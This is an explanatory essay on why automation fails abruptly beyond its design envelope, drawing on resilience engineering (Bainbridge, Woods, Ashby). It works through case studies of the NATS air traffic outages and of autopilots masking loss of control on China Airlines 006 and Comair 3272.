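# Why Automation Fails at the Edge of Its Competence, and What Resilience Engineering Says About It

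## What is brittle automation, and where does the idea come from?

Automation is brittle if it works well in the conditions its designers prepared it for but fails suddenly outside them. It may be an autopilot, a power-plant controller or a script that files invoices. Engineers and psychologists have written about the problem since at least the early 1980s. Since the early 2000s it has been a central concern of resilience engineering, the study of how organizations, machines and the people who run them keep going when something happens that nobody planned for.

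The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the classic aim of automation as replacing human manual control, planning and problem solving with automatic devices and computers. That description covers both a thermostat and a flight computer. The replacement is rarely complete. Bainbridge quoted an observation from 1975 that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and extend them. Whether a machine is brittle on its own is therefore a separate question from whether the machine and the people working with it are brittle as a system.

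### Envelopes and what lies past them

Automation is brittle when its performance collapses rapidly once events push it past its competence envelope, the range of conditions it can handle. David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who helped found resilience engineering, borrows the idea from the study of materials, where a glass rod takes load with no visible change and then snaps, while a copper one bends first. Every machine has a competence envelope, even if no one has written it down. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), by Woods, attributes these envelopes to finite resources and varying environments. The edge of an envelope may be sharp or blurred, he wrote, and it may move. People easily misjudge where it lies, usually through overconfidence.

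One common way for a system to collapse is through saturation, the state in which current demands have used up its ability to respond. For example, a heating system might hold a building at 20 degrees by opening a hot-water valve. On a mild day the valve is 30 percent open, and the other 70 percent is the system's capacity for maneuver, or its reserve. As the night gets colder, the valve opens further and the rooms stay at 20 degrees. At 100 percent the system is saturated, and if the night gets any colder, so do the rooms. Someone who watched only the room temperature would have missed the shrinking reserve. Engineers call this pattern decompensation when it ends in failure.

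Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that designers foresaw and modeled. The building's owner can make the heating more robust by installing a boiler big enough for the coldest night on record. But that boiler can't heat the building if the gas supply fails. Keeping people warm then takes adaptive capacity, the potential to change how one works when conditions change. For example, a caretaker might close half the rooms and carry electric heaters into the rest. Woods uses "graceful extensibility" for the ability to stretch past a limit when surprised, and he treats it as the direct opposite of brittleness.

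A system can also fail in a brittle way when it has plenty of spare capacity. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on automating engineering analysis, says scripted pipelines and rule-based workflows are brittle because they rely on predefined assumptions about data structures and the order of steps. If a supplier renames one column in a spreadsheet, a script that looks for the old name stops.

Cases like this affect which definition of brittleness to use, because Woods also offers a more technical one: too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. This gives engineers something to measure, but it fits the boiler better than the script. It also makes the explanation part of the definition, so a system that cannot stretch counts as brittle before anyone has watched it fail. Defining brittleness descriptively, as rapid collapse past the edge of competence, lets us use evidence to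 determine the cause.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a delivery firm is choosing between two automated dispatch systems. It grades demand from level 1, a quiet morning, to level 10, the heaviest load it has handled. The gradual system assigns 98 percent of orders correctly at level 1 and loses four percentage points with each further level, falling to 62 percent at level 10. The threshold system assigns every order correctly up to level 8 and none at levels 9 and 10. If the firm gives each level equal weight, both systems average 80 percent.

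| Demand levels in the record | Gradual system | Threshold system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 to 8 | 84% | 100% |
| 9 and 10 | 64% | 0% |

The average cannot separate them because it is a weighted sum over conditions:

$$\bar{R} = \sum_d p(d)\,R(d)$$

Here $R(d)$ is the success rate at demand level $d$ and $p(d)$ is the weight of that level in the record. Many different curves $R(d)$ give the same total. If the firm has records only for levels 1 to 8, the threshold system has a perfect history and looks like the better purchase, and more records from those levels would only reinforce that mistake.

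In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software magazine Increment, Woods said that reliability is a record of the past, and that using it as a guide assumes the future will resemble the past. His example was Houston, where Hurricane Harvey brought the third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. In terms of the formula, planners had given too little weight to high levels of $d$, where a cliff in $R(d)$ does the most damage.

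Some engineers now work with the curve directly. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act through physical machines, maps the severity of stress to the remaining operating margin. It defines stress capacity as the highest stress at which execution is still acceptable. The cliff is visible only on the whole curve, not in this one number, which also depends on a judgment about what is acceptable. If the delivery firm requires at least 75 percent, the threshold system has the larger stress capacity, level 8 against level 6. If the firm accepts 60 percent, the gradual system has the larger capacity, level 10 against level 8.

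Reliability still matters. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) treats the trade-off between reliability and resilience as one that designers impose unnecessarily, and points out that a reliable system often avoids the triggering failure altogether. But a good average becomes misleading when a buyer or regulator takes it as evidence about conditions it barely includes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

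In 1983, Bainbridge answered the question of who deals with levels 9 and 10, drawing mainly on process industries, with some examples from flight decks. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, interpret her term more pointedly as a solution that increases the problem.

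She began with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can specify, and this sets the machine's envelope. The operator is left with what falls outside it, "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that may come with little support.

Automation then makes that leftover job harder. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Physical skill deteriorates without use, so a long spell of monitoring can turn the experienced operator back into an inexperienced one. Yet when an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so he needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. Knowledge of the plant also fades without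 use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

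People are also poorly suited to monitoring. Drawing on vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more variables, the person cannot check its decisions in real time.

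Training solves only part of the problem, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for such cases. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The last irony she describes is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

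Bainbridge recommended against computers that degrade gracefully, because a slow decline is hard for the person monitoring them to spot. Automatic systems, she wrote, "should fail obviously". The gradual system in the dispatch example is therefore not necessarily the safer one, since a sudden failure with a loud alarm may well be safer than a slow decline that nobody notices. Because her objection is about detection, a designer could meet it with a system that loses function in steps and signals each one.

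The paper is limited as evidence. It is five pages long and relies on other researchers' experiments and on plant experience. Bainbridge conceded that the figures on designer error were hard to interpret and that the people who had them were reluctant to publish. She also reported results that favored automation. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She established a plausible mechanism by which automation can leave the hard cases to people and make those people worse at handling them, but not how often this happens.

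### The expert systems of the 1980s

While Bainbridge was writing about control, programmers were extending automation to judgment. An expert system is a program that applies knowledge taken from human specialists to a problem such as diagnosing a fault. Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, written while he was at a Westinghouse research center, described a session with a hypothetical expert system. The user starts the program, which controls what data the user gathers and then offers a solution for the user to accept or override. Designers judged such a program by whether its answers were usually correct, much as the dispatch firm relied on an average.

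Under this arrangement, the user must fetch data and catch bad answers. Catching a bad answer requires recognizing that a situation is beyond the program's capabilities, and Woods noted that researchers knew very little about how well people do this. He also asked how users would keep the necessary skill if the program normally did the diagnosing. Users also faced what he called a double bind. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle override the machine, but may never dare to if the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. To illustrate the user's position, Woods quoted a complaint about circuit-design software that does the whole layout except for five wires. The engineer does not know why the software placed anything where it did, and so must rethink the problem from the beginning.

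Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to diagnose problems of varying difficulty. Some situations were beyond the program's competence, and handling them required substantial knowledge and active participation from the technicians. Woods later cited the study for the idea of a joint cognitive system, in which people and machines share the mental work as a single unit. Woods (1994), in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, argued that anyone who introduces an "intelligent" machine is in effect designing a new human-machine team.

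A study of technicians and 1980s software cannot show how common such situations are elsewhere. It mattered more for changing the question from how often the program is right to how well the program and technician perform together when the program is wrong. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) later used the word "brittleness" more widely in *Behind Human Error*, applying it to instructions and strategies as well as to human-machine systems.

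### Columbia and the new field

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven crew members died. Woods was an advising investigator. According to Increment, he helped found resilience engineering in the early 2000s in response to several NASA accidents, including this one. He sees Columbia as a brittle failure of an organization, in which people under production pressure discounted evidence that the system was operating well outside its boundaries.

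In 2006, Erik Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson brought the approach together in an edited book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*. The book used "resilience" to mean the adaptive capacity that lets a system keep functioning when surprises challenge it, and Woods's chapter presented resilience as the opposite of brittleness. Other writers use the word for the ability to recover from disruptions, or to absorb a wider range of them. The terms are still not fully settled. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) places graceful extensibility under adaptive capacity, whereas Woods presents it as one way of conceiving resilience itself.

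The Columbia accident is an awkward founding case for a theory of automation, because Woods's account describes how an organization discounted evidence, and no autopilot or diagnostic program plays a part in it. Applying the lesson to machines is an argument by analogy, which needs support from events in which automation itself reached its limits.

### Two claims to test

This history produced the claims that automation tends to fail abruptly outside the conditions its designers provided for, and that people supply most of the capacity to cope in those conditions. In the conference lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods combined these claims into the finding that systems as designed are more brittle than their stakeholders realize, but fail less often because people in various roles adapt to fill the shortfalls. He said he had warned about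 brittle automation since 1987, and complained of the recurring reply that the next advance in AI or control theory will remove the problem.

Together, these claims are hard to refute. A long record without accidents might mean that the automation is not brittle or that people keep catching its failures. To tell which, an investigator needs records of specific events in which a machine left its envelope, showing how fast performance fell and who or what restored it. Machines that run with nobody at the controls are also useful evidence, because no operator is there to catch their failures.

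The word "most" also needs care. Woods says in the lecture only that some people, in some roles, are the improvised source of the extra capacity. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* likewise identifies human operators as the part of a complex system that can provide flexibility without a loss of reliability, but leaves open how much they contribute. Bainbridge ended by cautioning that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time to think, but are less effective under time pressure. An abrupt failure may leave them very little time.

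## Why can designers not anticipate every condition?

An automated system can handle a condition only if its designers gave it a suitable response, or a rule that happens to produce one. Designers have limited time and money, so they can build in and test only a limited number of responses and conditions before the system goes into service. Mathematics also puts some exact limits on what they can achieve. Two failures at NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, suggest that ordinary mistakes matter as well.

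### Matching responses to disturbances

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated the best-known limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must cancel. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities.

In a simpler version of the heating system, the building settles at 20, 16, 12 or 8 degrees without heat, depending on the weather. The heater is either off or on, and switching it on adds 8 degrees.

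| Weather | Heater off | Heater on | Steadiest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20° | 28° | 20° (off) |
| Cool | 16° | 24° | 16° (off) |
| Cold | 12° | 20° | 20° (on) |
| Freezing | 8° | 16° | 16° (on) |

However the owner uses the switch, the rooms will have at least two temperatures over the winter. Each setting gives 20 degrees in only one kind of weather, so two settings can cover only two kinds. A heater with four settings, adding 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees, could keep the rooms at 20 degrees in all four kinds of weather.

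Ashby also put the law in terms of entropy, which measures variety in bits and takes account of how often each possibility occurs. A choice among $n$ equally likely possibilities carries $\log_2 n$ bits. If the response depends only on the disturbance, then:

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

Here $H(D)$ is the entropy of the disturbances, $H(R)$ that of the responses and $H(E)$ that of the outcomes. Four equally likely kinds of weather have 2 bits of entropy and two settings have at most 1, so the room temperature must have at least 1 bit. The inequality holds because anyone who knows the setting can work out the weather from the room temperature, so the temperature must carry at least as much information as the setting leaves unknown about the weather.

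The law shows that having enough responses is necessary to control every outcome, but not that it is sufficient. A heater with four settings that add 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees would still leave the building at four different temperatures, because none of the settings is strong enough.

A regulator can also reduce the disturbances that reach it. With good insulation, the unheated building might only ever be at 20 or 12 degrees, and then the on-off heater is enough. Air traffic managers similarly limit how many aircraft may enter a piece of airspace. An owner who is happy with anything between 16 and 20 degrees doesn't need a better heater either.

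So the law is a weaker argument against automation than it first appears. A critic who claims that a particular machine must fail has to show that it will face more kinds of disturbance than it can respond to, and that nothing will filter them out. Counting conditions can also exaggerate the problem, because a single rule may produce a very large number of responses. For example, a thermostat that calculates a valve position does not need a separate instruction for every temperature.

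### Designs tuned to a forecast

Designers can't prepare a system for every disturbance, so they have to choose which ones to design for. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied the consequences using simple models, such as forests with firebreaks. They found that systems optimized for an uncertain environment became robust to the disturbances they were designed for but extremely sensitive to unanticipated ones and to design flaws. They later called such systems "robust yet fragile".

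For example, a forester might have four units of firebreak to divide between the west and east sides of a forest. A fire burns 60 hectares divided by the number of units on the side where it starts, and 90 percent of fires are forecast to start in the west and 10 percent in the east. The best split is three units in the west and one in the east. Western fires then burn 20 hectares and eastern fires 60, for an average of 24, compared with 30 for an even split.

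If the wind patterns change and 90 percent of fires start in the east, the optimized forest loses an average of 56 hectares per fire, while the evenly protected one still loses 30. Relying on the forecast saves the forester 6 hectares per fire when it is right and loses an extra 26 when it is reversed. If those are the only two possibilities, the even split loses less on average once the chance of a reversal exceeds about 19 percent.

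The trade-off depends on the fixed budget. With eight units, the forester could put four on each side and beat the original design in both cases. Carlson and Doyle's result is therefore a warning about optimizing with scarce resources, and it doesn't show that every safety improvement creates a weakness somewhere else. A designer also can't use it to identify which forecasts are wrong.

### What a clean record can prove

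Testing is the obvious way to find out. Unfortunately, a long run of successes establishes less than people tend to assume. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for a small $p$ gives:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. A system that has run 3,000 times without failing could still fail about once in 1,000 runs.

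Even this bound holds only if the future resembles the past, an assumption Woods warned about. It also counts every trial as new evidence, although many may be nearly identical. NATS had a very long record of this kind when its flight-plan software stopped in 2023.

### August 2023: two waypoints with one name

The software, FPRSA-R, extracts the UK part of each flight plan and converts it into the format that the controllers' flight data system uses. At 08:32 on August 28, 2023, a busy bank holiday Monday, it received a plan for a transatlantic flight. NATS (2023) explained in a preliminary report a week later that the plan contained two waypoints with the same name, about 4,000 nautical miles apart and both outside the UK. The local news site About Manchester identified them as Devil's Lake and Deauville, which share the code DVL.

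The file held the route as the airline had filed it, along with a longer list of waypoints that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, had added. FPRSA-R used the longer list to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace, then searched for those points in the airline's version. It found the entry point, but the exit point was missing, which the filing rules allow, so it tried the next waypoint and then the one after that. This was DVL, near the end of the route, but the only DVL in the airline's version was the other waypoint with that name, near the beginning.

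The software could not extract a valid UK route because the exit point was on the wrong side of the Atlantic. It shut itself down to avoid sending wrong data to a controller. The backup took over, applied the same logic to the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, which protects against a broken server. But in Ashby's terms it added no variety for this kind of disturbance, because both machines ran the same program and would respond in the same way.

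Controllers could still work, because the flight data system held four hours of earlier plans and staff could type in new ones, but they could not type fast enough to replace the automated system, which handled more than 800 plans an hour at peak. According to its final report, NATS first capped traffic at 360 flights an hour across its two control centers, about 75 percent of expected demand. By 13:00 the cap was 30, although aircraft already in the air and flights from outside the European region were exempt. Engineers restarted the software and then the servers without success, partly because the error log did not identify the plan responsible. They called the manufacturer at 12:39, and by 12:58 its staff had told them how to isolate the message.

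Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. NATS's preliminary count was 5,592 flights that day, against a forecast of 7,536, and NATS found no air traffic safety events. The Independent (2024) reported that more than 700,000 passengers faced disruption. This is mixed evidence for the claim that people supply most of the capacity to cope. People kept the flights safe and eventually fixed the fault, but they could replace only a small part of the machine's output.

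### Could anyone have foreseen it?

NATS argued that the failure was extremely hard to predict. To trigger it, a flight plan needed at least six attributes at once, such as duplicate waypoints on either side of UK airspace and a missing exit point. If the plan had lacked any one of them, the software would have processed it normally. NATS said that testing every combination was "not feasible", so the testers had used large volumes of historic and simulated plans instead.

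A plan with just 40 yes-or-no attributes would have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. Running them all at 800 plans an hour would take about 157,000 years.

The same report, however, undercuts the argument. NATS had written the manufacturer a guide to translating routes that included the condition needed to handle this plan, but the manufacturer missed it while writing the code. A line-by-line check of the code against the guide might have caught the omission without anyone having to imagine the six attributes together. International bodies also knew that some waypoints shared names and had been trying to eliminate the duplicates. The failure was far from a fundamental surprise, which is an event that shows people's beliefs about a system to be wrong.

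I would therefore not use 2023 as a pure example of the limits of foresight.

 

Its main lesson is about the gap between what an organization knows and what its software does.

### How rare is "one in 15 million"?

The Cyprus Mail reported that NATS's investigation had found a "one in 15 million" event. The number appears to come from the software's history. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, and both the main system and the backup had failed once. If so, the number is a count of past events, not an estimate based on how often the six attributes occur together.

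A one-in-15-million event is also less rare than it sounds. NATS handles more than 2.5 million flights in a typical year, so an event that affects one flight in 15 million should happen about every six years. FPRSA-R processed 15 million flight plans in just under five years.

On the day before the failure, NATS could have used the rule of three to estimate how often its system might fail. After 15 million plans with no total failure, the upper bound was one in 5 million, or about one failure every two years at 2.5 million flights a year. The estimate was still wide after the failure. If the first failure comes after 15 million independent trials, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about one in 4 million to one in 590 million, or from once in less than two years to once in more than two centuries. The evidence was even weaker than this calculation implies, because airlines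 file the same routes day after day, so 15 million plans contain far fewer than 15 million different tests.

FPRSA-R was one of about 270 systems at NATS. If each had an independent serious fault once a century, NATS would have two or three a year. Most would not stop national air traffic, but managers should still expect serious faults regularly, even though any one system would rarely have one.

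### September 2026: a millisecond

The next major failure came on September 8, 2026, in a different system, the National Airspace System (NAS), which is the core flight data system that FPRSA-R feeds. In its preliminary report, NATS (2026) blamed a "legacy and previously unknown software defect" and a very specific combination of events.

The failure began with a manual request for a squawk code, the number an aircraft transmits to identify itself. TechRadar's *'Unknown defect' grounded 2,000 UK flights in travel chaos* quotes the report as saying there was "nothing abnormal or invalid" about the request. The NAS paused the request when a higher-priority task arrived. When the request resumed, the code was corrupt, and the corruption spread to some later flight data. If the second task had arrived a millisecond earlier or later, nothing would have gone wrong.

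Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two tasks acts first. Ordinary testing is bad at finding these faults. If a tester sends the second message at a random moment within a second of the first, it will hit a one-millisecond window about once in 1,000 tries, so a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault takes about 3,000 tries. With 100 types of message, there are 10,000 ordered pairs to check, which would take about 30 million tries. Programmers have other methods, such as proving that a paused task always resumes with valid data, but someone has to decide to apply them to that piece of old code.

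The 2023 software had stopped within seconds. This time the first corrupt data appeared at 10:00, and all UK departures had stopped by 12:45, according to a Cyber Monitoring Centre analysis described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*. A built-in safeguard cut the link between the NAS and the London control center. Controllers there lost some live flight data and had to hand aircraft over to neighboring units manually, but they could still talk to pilots and see aircraft on radar.

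NATS handled 6,094 flights that day against a forecast of about 8,000. It said more than 2,000 flights were "delayed, cancelled or diverted", and some news outlets reported this as 2,000 cancellations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the UK economy at about £33 million, based on 1,152 cancellations, and the total cost at as much as £76 million with overseas airlines included.

The September outage is a better example than the 2023 outage of a condition that nobody foresaw, though the evidence for this comes from NATS's own preliminary account. NATS promised a full report within 60 days. The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, is also reviewing the causes and is due to finish by March 8, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026).

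### Fixing the machine after each failure

Defenders of automation can reasonably reply that designers don't need to anticipate everything if they can extend the system each time it fails. NATS did this in 2023. It trained operators to recover from the same fault, filtered out flight plans that might trigger it and installed corrected software within 21 days. That September, NATS (2023) said the solution would avoid any possible recurrence. NATS says the 2026 failure was unrelated, so the repair seems to have held.

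Whether repairs make the whole system reliable depends on whether its failures come from a few common faults or many rare ones. Imagine two systems that each fail ten times a year. The first has 10 faults that each strike about once a year, and the second has 1,000 faults that each strike about once a century. In both systems, engineers permanently fix every fault the first time it appears. After five years, the first system fails roughly once every 15 years. The second still fails between nine and ten times a year, because its engineers have removed only about 50 of its 1,000 faults.

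NATS's recent record looks more like the second system. After the 2023 failure, NATS had a radar fault in July 2025, the NAS failure in September 2026 and, less than two weeks later, a problem at the Prestwick center that it called an unrelated "connectivity issue", as reported in Eastern Eye's *Ryanair blames UK air traffic control problems*. Four events are too few to settle the matter. They might also share a deeper cause, such as aging equipment or poor investment decisions, and fixing that cause would then prevent many failures at once. The Cyber Monitoring Centre warned that NATS's reliance on legacy systems raises the risk from undiscovered defects.

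But replacing old systems brings new faults. FPRSA-R was a replacement, less than five years old when it failed. On November 13, 2026, a network failure during an upgrade from copper to fiber-optic lines led the US Federal Aviation Administration to stop flights nationwide. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router that years of testing had not revealed. The agency's head blamed improper configuration and a bad installation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reported that the equipment maker's chief executive said the device had worked as L3Harris configured it.

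Extending automation after each failure works best when a few recurring faults cause most of the trouble and engineers can trace and fix them faster than conditions change. The failures also have to be tolerable. NATS could learn from a bad flight plan because it could cut traffic and keep the remaining aircraft apart while engineers looked for the cause. When an autopilot encounters an unforeseen condition, the crew can't cancel the flight to reduce their workload because they are already in the air.

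## How does automation hide growing trouble?

As long as an autopilot can offset a disturbance, the aircraft flies much as it did before. The crew may not know that anything is wrong, and they have no obvious reason to step in.

Any good controller hides trouble in this way. It compares the actual value with the desired one and acts to remove the difference, so people who watch only the actual value see only the part of the problem that the controller has not removed. In the heating example, the rooms stayed at 20 degrees until the valve was fully open.

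If the disturbance keeps growing, the controller eventually runs out of reserve. It still compensates as much as it can, but any further growth in the disturbance adds directly to the error. Woods lists this process, called decompensation, as one of three ways adaptive systems break down, and says the risk is that responses become too slow to keep pace with events.

### Measuring what is left

Control engineers can put a number on the reserve. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, define the capacity for maneuver of a single actuator, the device that carries out a control command, as:

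$$c(t) = 1 - \frac{|u(t)|}{u_{\max}}$$

Here $u(t)$ is the control input at time $t$ and $u_{\max}$ is its limit. The value is 1 when the control is centered and 0 when it is saturated.

Suppose an autopilot can turn the control wheel up to 20° either way and is trying to keep the wings level while something pulls the right wing down. Let $d$ be the amount of left wheel that would exactly cancel the pull. It starts at zero and grows by 0.2° per second. For each degree by which the wheel falls short, the aircraft rolls right at half a degree per second, so the bank angle $\phi$ changes at the rate:

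$$\dot{\phi} = 0.5\,(d - u)$$

The autopilot turns the wheel at 0.4° per second for each degree of bank and adds a correction that damps oscillations. To keep up with the pull, the wheel has to turn at 0.2° per second, which requires a steady bank of 0.2/0.4, or half a degree.

| Time | Wheel | Reserve $c$ | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 5° | 0.75 | 0.5° |
| 50 s | 10° | 0.50 | 0.5° |
| 75 s | 15° | 0.25 | 0.5° |
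| 100 s | 20° | 0 | 0.5° |
| 110 s | 20° | 0 | 5.5° |
| 120 s | 20° | 0 | 20.5° |
| 130 s | 20° | 0 | 45.5° |

For well over a minute, the crew sees a bank of half a degree, which few pilots would worry about. Half a minute after the wheel reaches its limit, the bank is more than 45°.

Until then, the bank depends on how fast the pull is growing, not on how strong it has become. If the pull stopped growing after 90 seconds, the bank would return to zero, even though the autopilot would have only a tenth of its reserve left. A stronger autopilot with 40° of wheel available would last 200 seconds instead of 100, but the crew would see the same half-degree bank throughout. If they switched it off just before the 200 seconds were up, they would face twice the pull they would have faced with the weaker one.

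A low reserve is not always alarming, since an aircraft could fly for hours at a steady $c$ of 0.1. Woods's risk of saturation compares the remaining capacity with what current and upcoming demands will require. In the example, the reserve is still 0.5 after 50 seconds, but at the present rate it will run out in another 50.

### China Airlines 006

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The Boeing 747SP was at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About 90 seconds later, the engine flamed out. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the flight data recorder to reconstruct what happened next.

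With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to yaw and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder. The autopilot had no control over the rudder, according to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), and could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It therefore kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left, up to its limit of 22.9°. Applying the formula for $c$ to the recorded wheel angles gives:

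| Time | Wheel (left) | Reserve $c$ | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 0.69 | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 0.13 | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 0 | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | 0 | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 0.04 | 23° right |

The heading changed by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. The captain was watching the airspeed, which was falling because the aircraft was too high to cruise on three engines. He used the autopilot to start a descent. When the speed kept dropping, he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft was banked 64° to the right.

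The aircraft rolled onto its back and then all the way around, with its nose as much as 68° below the horizon. Both pilots thought their attitude indicators, which show pitch and bank, had failed. The captain regained control only when the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. He leveled off at about 9,500 feet, after a fall of more than 31,000 feet that tore large pieces off the horizontal tail. Two people were seriously hurt, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco.

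The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, because the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It did not count the engine failure as a contributing factor. The crew had more than three minutes to react, and the same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights without further trouble. The captain's training manual called for trimming the rudder until the wheel was roughly centered and then disconnecting the autopilot. The recorder showed no rudder correction before he lost control.

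The autopilot ran out of capacity long before the aircraft did. The recorder showed that the wheel turned as far as 59° during the dive, more than twice the autopilot's limit, and the pilots also had the rudder. When $c$ reached zero at 10:13:43, a pilot who knew this could still have flown the aircraft normally.

### Comair 3272

Thin ice on a wing is harder for a crew to detect than a dead engine, which they can identify from the instruments. On January 9, 1997, Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, was descending toward Detroit on autopilot. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) concluded that thin, rough ice had built up on the wings during the descent. It said the pilots might not have noticed the aircraft's performance getting worse because the autopilot was flying through a series of descents, turns and speed reductions.

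The aircraft had deicing boots, rubber strips on the leading edges that inflate to crack the ice. Comair told its pilots not to use them until they saw a quarter to half an inch of ice. Embraer had changed its advice in 1996 to tell pilots to turn them on at the first sign of ice, but Comair had not adopted the change.

At 15:54:05 the aircraft began a left turn at 4,000 feet. Five seconds later it was banked 23°, close to the maximum of about 25° that the autopilot would command. The control wheel started to move back to the right, but the bank kept steepening. At 15:54:24 it passed 45°, the angle at which the autopilot disconnects automatically. The wheel swung from 18° right to 19° left, the bank went from 45° to 140° in less than two seconds, and all 29 people on board died.

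This was a less clear case of decompensation than Flight 006. The pilots' displays showed the growing bank for the last 14 seconds, and the bank angle triggered the disconnection, not a wheel that had reached the end of its travel. The accident also shows a weakness in $c$, which measures how much travel is left but not how much roll that travel will produce. Wind tunnel research and computer studies indicated that lowering an aileron on an iced wing could disrupt the airflow and reduce, or even reverse, the roll that the wheel was supposed to produce.

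For example, an autopilot might be using 10 of its 20 degrees to hold off a constant pull, so $c$ is 0.5. If ice then halves the effect of each degree, the autopilot needs all 20, and $c$ drops to zero although the pull has not changed. Eraslan and colleagues represent a failing actuator this way, multiplying its input by a factor between 0 and 1.

The NTSB put most of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for inadequate icing standards, for not ensuring that airlines adopted the approved deicing procedure, and for not requiring adequate minimum speeds in ice. It said the crew contributed by flying slowly in icing conditions with the flaps up, and Comair contributed by giving its pilots unclear guidance on minimum speeds. The findings list the autopilot's disconnection as one of several possible factors in the roll, but not as part of the probable cause.

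### Is the problem automation or silence?

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, used Flight 006 to argue that the real fault was inadequate feedback and that critics were blaming the wrong thing. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), published by the Royal Society in 1990, he asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of an autopilot. As the engine weakened, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

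Another of his cases came from a crew's voluntary report of a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. The flight engineer noticed that the level in one tank was falling when it should not have been, and mentioned it. The captain saw only then that the autopilot had turned the wheel to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll because one side was about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other.

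Norman also described a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The captain rarely answered his first officer even when well, so the first officer saw nothing unusual in his silence. Norman took this as evidence that poor communication is dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying. But the case weakens his thought experiment, which depends on people speaking up. Norman cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

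Norman's account of Flight 006 is wrong on one point. He wrote that once the autopilot reached its limit, the crew did not have enough time to determine the cause and act. According to the NTSB, the flight engineer had told the captain about the flameout, and 67 seconds passed between the wheel reaching its limit and the captain disconnecting the autopilot. But the captain didn't know how much the autopilot was doing to keep the wings level, which still supports Norman's main argument. An alert when $c$ fell to 0.13 would have given him 100 seconds' notice.

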